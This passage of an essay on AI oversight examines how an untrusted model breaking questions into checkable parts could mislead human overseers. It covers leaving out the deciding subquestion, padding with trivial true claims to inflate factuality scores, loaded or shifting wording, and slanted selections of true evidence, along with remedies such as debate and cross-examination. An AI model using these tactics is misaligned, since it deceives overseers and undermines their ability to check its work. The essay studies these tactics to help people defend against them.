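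Separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug, so using several helps for the same reason as asking several people to judge a leaf. Breitner built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

### What people still have to read

No checker can tell whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be any natural number. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 equals 0^3, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

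People soon notice a slip like this, because it makes a true theorem impossible to prove. A slip that makes a false claim provable is more dangerous. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, came across an error that could have had this effect. They were working on a conjecture, for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, that any finite Sidon set can be extended to a finite perfect difference set. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. In a perfect difference set, the numbers wrap around at some modulus v, like hours on a clock, and every nonzero difference occurs exactly once.

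Alexeev and Mixon showed that the conjecture is false, because the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be extended in this way. But the existing Lean version of the conjecture accidentally allowed v to be zero. With a modulus of zero, the numbers never wrap around, so a perfect difference set has to be infinite, and every finite Sidon set can be extended to one. Unless something else in the statement ruled out infinite sets, Lean could therefore have accepted a proof of the formal version even though the conjecture itself is false. Alexeev and Mixon added consistency checks to their own work to guard against such errors.

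Such mistakes are fairly common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose maintainers have corrected 291 that did not match their intended meaning. In at least 83% of those cases, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the translation introduced the error. In others, the original was unclear. When Aristotle solved another of Erdős's problems in January 2026, the problem's wording was so vague that nobody was sure the proof addressed what Erdős had meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

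*Formal Conjectures* requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Its maintainers also test definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them, and these tests and other supporting results make up more than a third of the collection. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When one succeeds, it is usually because the statement was wrong.

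A theorem can also be true and correctly checked but not be the one people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counted about 38, out of 290 results with code, where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that it did.

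How much people have to read depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated with definitions already in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of it, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these carefully, and thought Axiom's proof was itself the best evidence that the statement was right. A proof is good evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but much weaker evidence against one that makes it too easy to prove.

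The hospital would be in a worse position than the mathematicians. A program could check the arithmetic in the hospital's tree, and perhaps whether a quoted recovery rate matches the trial report. But the question "should the hospital switch?" has no agreed formal statement, and no rule of logic determines which facts about a drug are enough to answer it.

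## Decompositions that leave out the deciding step

The argument for checking parts begins with the premise that correct answers to the subquestions give the correct answer to the main question. That premise fails when every listed subquestion has the same answer in two possible states of the world but the main question has different answers. Correct answers to the listed subquestions then don't settle the main question, because the decomposition omits the deciding step, a subquestion whose answer would distinguish the two states.

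In the hospital's case, suppose the model leaves out the question about other medicines. The new drug might be harmless alongside the blood thinner that many of the patients take, or the combination might make them bleed. The recovery rates, the price and the other answers would be the same either way, so the committee could check the five remaining leaves perfectly without learning which is true.

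Almost no real decomposition rules out every surprise, so the practical question is how likely an unlisted fact is to reverse the decision. Suppose that, given the five answers, switching has a 95% chance of being right if the drug doesn't interact with the blood thinner and a 5% chance if it does. If 30% of similar drugs interact with it, the overall chance that switching is right is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. A committee that never thinks of interactions will estimate that chance at close to 95%.

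The true figure is even lower if the model chose what to leave out. Suppose it always leaves out the question when the drug interacts, and leaves it out half the time when the drug doesn't. The omission then raises the probability of an interaction from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. But the committee can draw this inference only if it notices that the question is missing.

### Ought's film-review experiment

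In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones when each person judges a single step. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations that supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The experts who argued for false claims were in effect untrusted decomposers.

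The judges did not see the review. Some read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others judged the joining step by reading the main claim with its subclaims and estimating how likely the main claim would be if every subclaim were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a tree only if every step scored above a threshold.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Participants made 826 of these judgements from the claim alone, without a tree, and did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims.

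With full trees, which Ought calls depth 2, the procedure accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, its recall (the share of true claims it accepted) was 0.42, and it classified 69% of all claims correctly.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the threshold and the rule for combining judges after seeing the data. For full trees, the best rule took the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates for each step, which is close to the lowest estimate, and required it to exceed 23%. One sceptical judge could therefore cause a tree to be rejected. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision and accuracy both fell to about 0.6. Shallower trees, which had quotations but no subclaims, did nearly as well as full trees when they had their own fitted rule, with a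 precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65. The experiment therefore doesn't show that splitting the claims into subclaims helped.

Ought then used the 25th-percentile rule to study the mistakes. Nine false claims had passed, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight of the nine. Most of the trees had both problems, so it is unclear how many would have passed because of an omission alone.

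One false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In Ought's simplified version, it had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
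- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these four establishes what the reviewer was glad to see spread, although together they sound very much like the main claim. The reviewer was in fact glad to see the film's artistic take on history spread. A reviewer who cared only about the art could have written a review that fits all four.

The second expert could see the gap but had no way to point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, of up to about 200 characters. No passage connected the reviewer's excitement to the politics, and a review doesn't normally contain a sentence that could be quoted to show such an omission.

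Even when contrary evidence existed, it could be too spread out to quote. Another false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, citing lines that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the clues were scattered through the review. Ought described a common pattern in which a quotation alone makes a false claim seem more than 60% likely, while the whole review, perhaps 5,000 characters long, makes it seem less than 10% likely.

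Ought suggested letting opponents write their own claims as well as quote, but had not tried it. It also warned against generalising from the experiment. Ought employees wrote both the claims and the trees and knew what the experiment was for, and some judges saw several steps of the same tree. The judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

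### Fault trees with missing branches

Psychologists had already measured how people respond to an incomplete list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, like those engineers draw to work out how a complex system could go wrong. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, mischief and all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

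Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Anyone who allowed for the gap should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those of a repeat with professional car mechanics:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
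|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Pruning the tree roughly doubled the students' figure for other problems in one group and tripled it in the other. But the students moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share to that category, and divided the rest among the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If the same holds for a hospital committee, a tree that lists fewer dangers will make the drug seem safer overall.

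The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. But in the study's own figures, the mechanics did better than that description suggests. They moved 41% of the missing share into the "other" branch, compared with 16% for students who had lost the same branches, although the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more were less biased but still failed to adjust fully. An overseer who knows much less than the decomposer is probably closer to the students than to the mechanics.

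Researchers have disagreed about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that nobody has listed. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count a missing cause under a remaining branch. Or they may find the tree credible and assume that it covers everything that matters. Russo and Kolzow found that the failure to think of unlisted causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories can add to it.

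Warning people that an untrusted decomposer might be dishonest would solve much of the problem if they mainly trusted the tree too much, but it wouldn't help a committee member think of a drug interaction that the tree leaves out. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) argue in *The illusion of information adequacy* that people rarely consider what they might be missing and so assume they have enough information. Their experiment had 1,261 participants, some of whom received only about half the information about an imaginary decision.

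### Padding with easy parts

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch of the tree into two made people think it was more important. A decomposer can use this effect by adding parts instead of removing them. For instance, the model could replace the hospital's question about price with separate questions about price, storage, delivery, packaging and shelf life, all with answers that favour the new drug.

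How much padding helps depends on how the overseer combines the answers. If one false leaf is enough to reject a tree, adding true leaves can't make up for it, but they can use up the time available for finding it. Padding is much more effective when the overseer scores a tree by the share of leaves that pass. A tree with one false leaf out of five scores 80%, and adding 15 trivially true leaves raises the score to 95%.

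Many automatic measures of factual accuracy score an answer by the share of its claims that are supported. FActScore, for example, splits a model's answer into small claims and checks each against Wikipedia. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that such scores are easy to inflate. A biography of Joe Biden that only repeats ten times that Biden is a human would get a perfect score.

Mistral-7B, a small language model, raised its FActScore from 54.0% to 83.0% after being trained to write biographies full of obvious facts. Training it to repeat itself instead gave a score of 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious. In another test, about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies were made false, and filler was then added. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

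The proposed remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count before anyone checks them. It gives each claim c a weight of −log P(c | H), where H is a set of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". A claim that is 99% likely given H has a weight of about 0.01, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. To remove most repetition, CORE considers only sets of claims in which none follows from another, and it picks the set with the greatest total weight.

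The weights also prevent a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If an answer includes both the claim that a coin landed heads and the claim that it landed tails, ordinary scoring marks one claim correct and gives 50%. CORE can select the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which is false, so the score is zero.

With CORE, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its obvious ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that CORE protects against every trick, and it depends on other models to judge which claims follow from which. It also does not address omissions, since it only selects from the claims an answer contains.

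Later scoring methods are meant to reward coverage as well as accuracy, but some also reward padding. VeriScore measures recall by comparing the number of supported claims with K, the typical number of claims in answers to similar questions. If K is 20, an answer with ten supported claims has a recall of 50%, and adding ten supported but irrelevant claims raises it to 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) instead reports the number of supported claims, and adds a separate score for helpfulness so that a true but irrelevant answer doesn't score best.

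Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined the training reward from that work. Its main term, which measures accuracy, is S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number of supported claims. An answer with five claims, all true, scores 5/6 (0.83). An answer with 19 true claims and one false claim scores 19/21 (0.90), even if most of the true claims are irrelevant. The full reward also has a relevance term, but Amatya and colleagues found that the accuracy term outweighed it, so the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

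That makes the reward open to gaming, but their experiment doesn't show that training made the model pad more. The trained model used such filler in 36% of its biographies, while the methods that gave long answers typically used it in about two fifths. Training was also shorter than in the original work. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they reviewed.

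*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall against a list of facts that a good answer should contain, and can weight them by importance. If the hospital's six leaves count equally, a tree without the interaction question has a recall of 83%. If that question has a weight of five and the others one each, recall falls to 50%. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that even a weighted list is too crude because it can't express open-ended coverage or how facts should be ordered and grouped. It proposes a structured marking scheme instead. Such methods can penalise both padding and omission, but someone first has to know what a complete answer contains, and an overseer who needs a decomposition usually doesn't know that.

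### Asking separately whether the parts suffice

One remedy is to ask the overseer, separately from any check of the leaves, whether the answers would settle the question if they were all true. Ought's judges answered nearly the same question about each joining step and still missed the gaps. It may help to ask instead for a counterexample, a way that all five answers could be right and the switch could still harm patients. Ought did not test that wording. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that people do better when someone alerts them that information may be missing. A hospital could give that alert with every tree, though repetition may weaken its effect.

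AI models could do the same job, but they also have trouble with it. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Several models found inserted text almost perfectly, but the best average score on removed text was 71.2 out of 100. The researchers suggest that this is because a model's attention mechanism can't attend to text that is absent. Placing a marker at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average, but people checking a decomposition could only add such markers if they already knew what was missing.

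*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task much closer to the hospital's. AI tools now draft doctors' notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model often checks the notes against the transcript. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it was something added or altered.

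The researchers tried eight versions of the checking model. Each version judged one note at a time against the transcript, and they then compared its results for the two notes in each pair. Counting ties as half, the note with added or altered content scored worse than its correct twin 79% to 94% of the time. For notes with omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

Telling the model to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. In one version, the instruction raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of complete notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. These models answered without reasoning first. A Gemini model that did reason flagged under 4% of complete notes, so its flags were informative, but it caught only about 20% of omissions.

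Fox and colleagues got better results when they changed the task. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether each fact was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt that told one model to do both steps, with ample room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. A physician on the research team, who did not know which method had given which verdict, compared the first method with the best of the eight earlier versions on ten notes where they disagreed, and sided with the first method every time.

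A committee could copy this procedure by listing what the decision depends on before it opens the model's tree. It could then check the tree against a list that the model's choice of questions had not shaped. The doctors' notes are an easier case, however, because the transcript contains every fact that the note should include. No such document exists for the choice of a drug, so the list is limited by the committee's own knowledge, unless a second model writes the list.

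People may not share the models' weakness at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But those doctors knew what a message to a patient should say, so the result gives less reason to expect that a committee member who has never studied pharmacology would notice an omission.

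### Requiring an "anything else" part

A second remedy is to end every decomposition with a part for whatever the other parts leave out. The fault-tree experiments test this fairly directly, because every tree, full or pruned, had a branch for all other problems. The students still gave that branch far too little weight. A part labeled "anything else" reminds people that the list may be incomplete but doesn't help them think of what is missing.

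The hospital could instead estimate the size of the box from experience. If one in ten of its past drug changes had to be reversed for a reason that nobody had listed, the committee could start from 10%, however complete the tree looks. But that figure would come from trees that honest people wrote, and it could be much higher for a model that leaves things out on purpose.

The requirement is more useful if the decomposer has to fill in the box. If the model must state that no other fact about the drug or the patients would reverse the recommendation, it can't leave out the interaction without putting a false statement in the tree. The committee can't confirm such a statement from a price list or a trial report, and judging it may be nearly as hard as answering the original question. Refuting it is much easier, since one page of prescribing information that mentions the blood thinner is enough.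 Ought's second expert had no such statement to refute. A quotation could not show that the argument about the Chinese film had a gap, but it could have contradicted a claim that the reviewer had no other reason to be glad.

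## Subquestions worded to mislead

A decomposition can include every question that matters and still mislead, because the untrusted model that writes it also chooses the wording. Checking the subquestions works only if each judge reads them in the sense used to combine the answers.

### Four devices

A subquestion can take for granted the claim in dispute. Suppose the hospital's tree includes the subquestion "Why do patients fall less often on the new drug?" with the answer that the drug doesn't make them drowsy. A pharmacist confirms this from the prescribing information, and the leaf passes. The committee then counts fewer falls as a benefit, although nobody has checked whether patients fall less often. Lawyers use the same device. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which covers courtroom questioning, explains in its rating guidelines that a cross-examiner's questions are not evidence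 in theory, but that statements embedded in them can influence how jurors see a witness.

A term can also change its meaning between a leaf and the joining step, so that each step is sound under one meaning but no single meaning makes both sound. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater who claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two counts can be added, but the second should be one, because 7 is the only prime left.

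An untrusted model can also mislead by leaving out context that would reverse the answer. A doctor who sees only the question "Is a 15-point fall in blood pressure a good result?" will probably think of patients with high blood pressure and say yes. But in the full tree, the question belongs to a branch about patients whose blood pressure is already low, for whom the same fall could be dangerous. The model that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* made this kind of error without anyone intending it.

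Parts that are each true can together suggest something false. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, every event in it is still true, but the outing seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame onto Amy.

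Zheng and colleagues used a language model to reorder the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the reordered summaries from accurate ones. The score is roughly the chance that a checker rates an accurate summary above a reordered one, so guessing gives 50%. The claim-by-claim method FActScore scored 50.5% with the model GPT-4o mini, while the same model scored 64.2% when it checked each summary whole. Splitting the summaries into claims removed the evidence of deception, although checking them whole was still far from reliable. A new method that also checked the order of events did over 8% better than the existing claim-by-claim methods, but it can catch a false implication only if the implication depends on order.

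Hu, He and colleagues found that most of the models they tested often accepted unsupported conclusions from pieces of evidence that were each true, and that majority voting didn't solve the problem (*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, 2026).

### OpenAI's physics debates

Barnes and colleagues encountered several of these tricks at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, while testing debate with people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and another defended a worse one. A judge without their expertise had ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

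In early free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour did not decide reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do better when they presented their own breakdown than when they only attacked the dishonest one, so later rules had both sides make their case at the same time.

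The later rules also required each argument to consist of two to four claims, with a total limit of 250 characters. Each side could object to the other's argument, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest round. This structure was meant to stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject, but it gave them more room to exploit ambiguity, because 250 characters are too few to define an unfamiliar concept in physics.

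For instance, one debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water need not. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent challenged the rise in displacement, and the ice and the air when the opponent challenged the spill.

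Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also had to be brief. Honest debaters could try to explain that the meaning had shifted, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit. The researchers ran most of these debates among themselves to find flaws to fix, so the debates show that such tactics can defeat attentive judges, but not how often.

### Asking which answer is better

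In their 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano describe a way to handle disputed presuppositions. Their example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so a judge who has to call the sentence true or false has no good option. Under the revised rules, debaters answer questions instead of defending claims, and each can propose a different answer to the other's question. The judge then picks the better answer.

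In the hospital, an opponent could respond to "Why do patients fall less often?" with "They don't, because the trials found no difference." The committee would then have to compare this with the answer about drowsiness, and could settle the matter by checking the trial reports. A pharmacist who sees only the original answer and has to mark it right or wrong isn't prompted to make that comparison.

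The rules also had to deal with true claims that carry a false implication. The honest debater had been required to choose one of the opponent's claims for the next round, and when all of them were true, there was nothing useful to choose. Barnes and Christiano added a further question to every round: given these questions and answers, which overall answer is better? They call it a meta-debate question. It works like this:

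1. The dishonest debater gives several true answers that seem to support a wrong conclusion.
2. The honest debater accepts them all and chooses the added question as the subject of the next round.
3. Both sides argue about whether the answers support the conclusion, using new subquestions.
4. The judge decides this narrower dispute, or the debaters split it again.

In the story about Amy, the honest debater could accept that every event happened and argue that the violence came first. The judge would then only need to know the date of each event. In Ought's film-review experiment, the opponent could quote the review but could not make this kind of argument.

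The added question lets an opponent attack the joining step in the same way it can attack a leaf, but the opponent still has to notice what is wrong with the step.

### Cross-examining a saved copy

Neither rule prevents a debater from choosing a convenient meaning late in the debate. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
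2. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy knows what came before the statement, but not which part of the argument the opponent has decided to challenge.
3. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, to see whether the answers agree.
4. The opponent uses the answers to decide what to challenge, and can show any of them to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

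In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater challenges the joining step, because the ice's displacement can rise without the total rising. If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

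The dishonest debater wants to give whichever answer suits the challenge, but its copies answer without knowing what the challenge will be. When a term has two possible meanings, the copies must choose one of them with a probability of at least 50%. If they answer independently, asking ten times will produce that meaning at least once with a probability of at least 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%. The honest debater can then attack the step that fails under that meaning, and the dishonest debater must either defend a false step or switch meanings and contradict an answer that the judge can read.

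A committee could use the same method on the subquestion "Is the new drug safe for patients over 70?" It would restore the model to its state when it wrote the tree and ask whether "patients over 70" includes those who take a blood thinner. If the answer is yes, the trials of patients on no other drugs don't support the leaf. If the answer is no, the joining step can't apply the leaf's answer to patients who take a blood thinner.

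In complexity theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle a wider class of problems. The practical evidence is informal, since Barnes and colleagues say only that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples.

### What the remedy assumes about copies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines cross-examination as questioning independent copies that cannot communicate. With a language model, developers can do this by running several copies, or by removing earlier debate messages from the model's context before questioning it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

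Nobody can copy a person in this way, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, whenever an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. They had to use this in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

Another substitute would have used teams of two. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement would answer the same question as the debater. A member of the other team would then try to tell which answer came from the teammate, and a correct guess would win the debate. The researchers had not tested this version. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expected to lose would have a reason to challenge an honest answer.

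Even with real copies, the question must not reveal what has happened since the copy was made. If the committee mentions blood thinners when explaining why it is asking, the copy can work out which answer would be safest. Notes that a model keeps outside the conversation could reveal the same thing. Copies may also give the same answer simply because they reason the same way, which is harmless because an answer that every copy gives is a commitment.

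The theoretical argument for cross-examination also assumes that the honest debater is a copy of the dishonest one. The honest debater therefore knows how the other would answer any question, and so which questions to ask. A hospital committee would have to ask the model what it meant, and might not realise that "patients over 70" was ambiguous.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that a copy might evade a question by saying that it is badly framed and that neither answer is right. They argued that the debater couldn't later rely on the disputed statement, because the opponent could show the judge the copy's reply. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

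Repeated questioning can also hurt honest debaters. If an honest model misstates its meaning 2% of the time, it has about an 18% chance of giving at least one bad answer in ten, and a dishonest opponent could show the judge only that answer. Training might be unstable too, because a debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent, which may be a copy of it, while staying consistent with its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspected that the game has no stable solution.

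Cross-examination can also produce the right verdict and still leave an unfair overall impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true claims can support the same correct answer, so a debater can choose among them. In the form of cross-examination they model mathematically, a debater estimates a probability at each step, and the judge accepts an estimate disputed by the opponent if it is close enough to the truth.

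The debater can therefore shade many estimates slightly in one direction and still win. Each shaded estimate conveys very little about an unrelated matter, but the total conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of steps. In the hospital example, the recommendation to switch might be right while the choice of evidence gives the committee too high an opinion of the drug's manufacturer. Holland and colleagues propose looking for persistent deviations across many steps, which narrows the range of such strategies but gives the judge more work.

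### Answering subquestions in isolation

Factored cognition usually hides much more information than cross-examination, where the only thing hidden from a copy is what happened after its statement. In factored cognition, each answerer sees little except one subquestion. This isolation can make a model's explanation of its answer more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model reached that answer.

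*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. It used three methods: reasoning step by step, writing and answering subquestions in one context, and answering each subquestion in a separate context before combining the answers. For the Scooby-Doo question, the subquestions covered what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.

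| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was added | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
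| Change in accuracy when every worked example had the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The researchers measured the effect of cutting the reasoning short by showing the model only part of it and recording whether the model still gave the same answer. A higher score means the model needed more of the reasoning. They also inserted a mistake into one step and had the model rewrite the steps that followed. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning.

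Separate contexts helped most clearly when the question suggested a wrong answer. A model given only "How big is a kangaroo's pouch?" has no information about which answer the user prefers. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 72.6% for separate contexts and 64.7% for step-by-step reasoning, although step-by-step reasoning was more accurate without one.

The results for added mistakes are weaker evidence for isolation, because most of the improvement appeared as soon as the model used subquestions, even in a single context. The instructions also differed. When the model combined answers from separate contexts, its prompt included an instruction to treat them as correct and defer to them entirely. That alone could have made the model more sensitive to missing or altered reasoning. It would also be dangerous for an overseer to follow that instruction with an untrusted decomposer's tree.

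Isolation also had a drawback, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and then repeated them instead of fixing them. In a separate test, users described themselves before asking about politics, philosophy or AI research. The model disagreed with the user's view in 14.7% of answers with separate contexts and 4.7% with step-by-step reasoning. A model that ignored the user's view would disagree about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count the higher rate as greater faithfulness, because they thought the model had probably just failed to include the user's views in its subquestions.

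Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits when they repeated the method with two Qwen3.5 models and one Gemma 4 model in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. Their questions invited stereotypes. One described two women at a conference, one of whom used a wheelchair, and asked which knew her material. The researchers scored how closely each detail's effect on the answer matched how often the explanation gave it as a reason, with 1 as a perfect match. Separate contexts raised the scores from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On a second measure, whether the explanation helped another model predict the answers, two models improved slightly and one got worse.

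Luo and colleagues note that the model still sees the whole question when it chooses the subquestions, so a detail it never mentions can influence the choice. For the larger Qwen model, using separate contexts did not reduce the number of these hidden influences. Deleting every detail that the explanation didn't credit and then asking again halved the number, from 12 to 6.

Models that reason at length before they answer can still leave out of that reasoning what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that when a hint changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model's reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint about a quarter of the time. An earlier study found such failures much more often, perhaps partly because its hints were less explicit.

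### Who should see the context

Isolation helps most when the overseer trusts the decomposer but not the answerers. If the chief pharmacist writes the hospital's tree and models answer its subquestions, a model that sees only one subquestion can't easily slant its answer towards a particular conclusion. When the decomposer is untrusted, isolation can help it mislead the answerers. The doctor who approved of a 15-point fall in blood pressure didn't know which patients the question was about, and would have objected if told.

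Better-written subquestions can prevent some accidental errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the decomposer read the original question and the neighbouring sentences, and reason about the context, before it writes each claim for checking. But the decomposer still decides how much context to pass on, so an untrusted decomposer can leave out details that would change the answer.

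The hospital could instead ask each answerer twice. The doctor would first record an answer without seeing the rest of the tree. The committee would then show the doctor the rest, explain how it planned to use the answer and ask whether the answer still held. Because the doctor would have given the first answer without knowing which conclusion the tree supported, a change would show that the context mattered, and the committee could ask why. The doctor might have noticed that the patients already had low blood pressure, or might have been swayed by the model's argument. Asking twice would take more of the doctor's time, and it would fail if the tree never mentioned the patients' blood pressure.

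## Parts that people judge badly and errors that parts share

A tree can contain every question that matters, worded unambiguously, and still fail because people misjudge its leaves. The argument for checking the parts assumes that the overseer judges each leaf well and that the mistakes do not all occur together. In recent experiments, people who checked a model's work often accepted its errors. Separately, many leaves that look sound can depend on one mistake.

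### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

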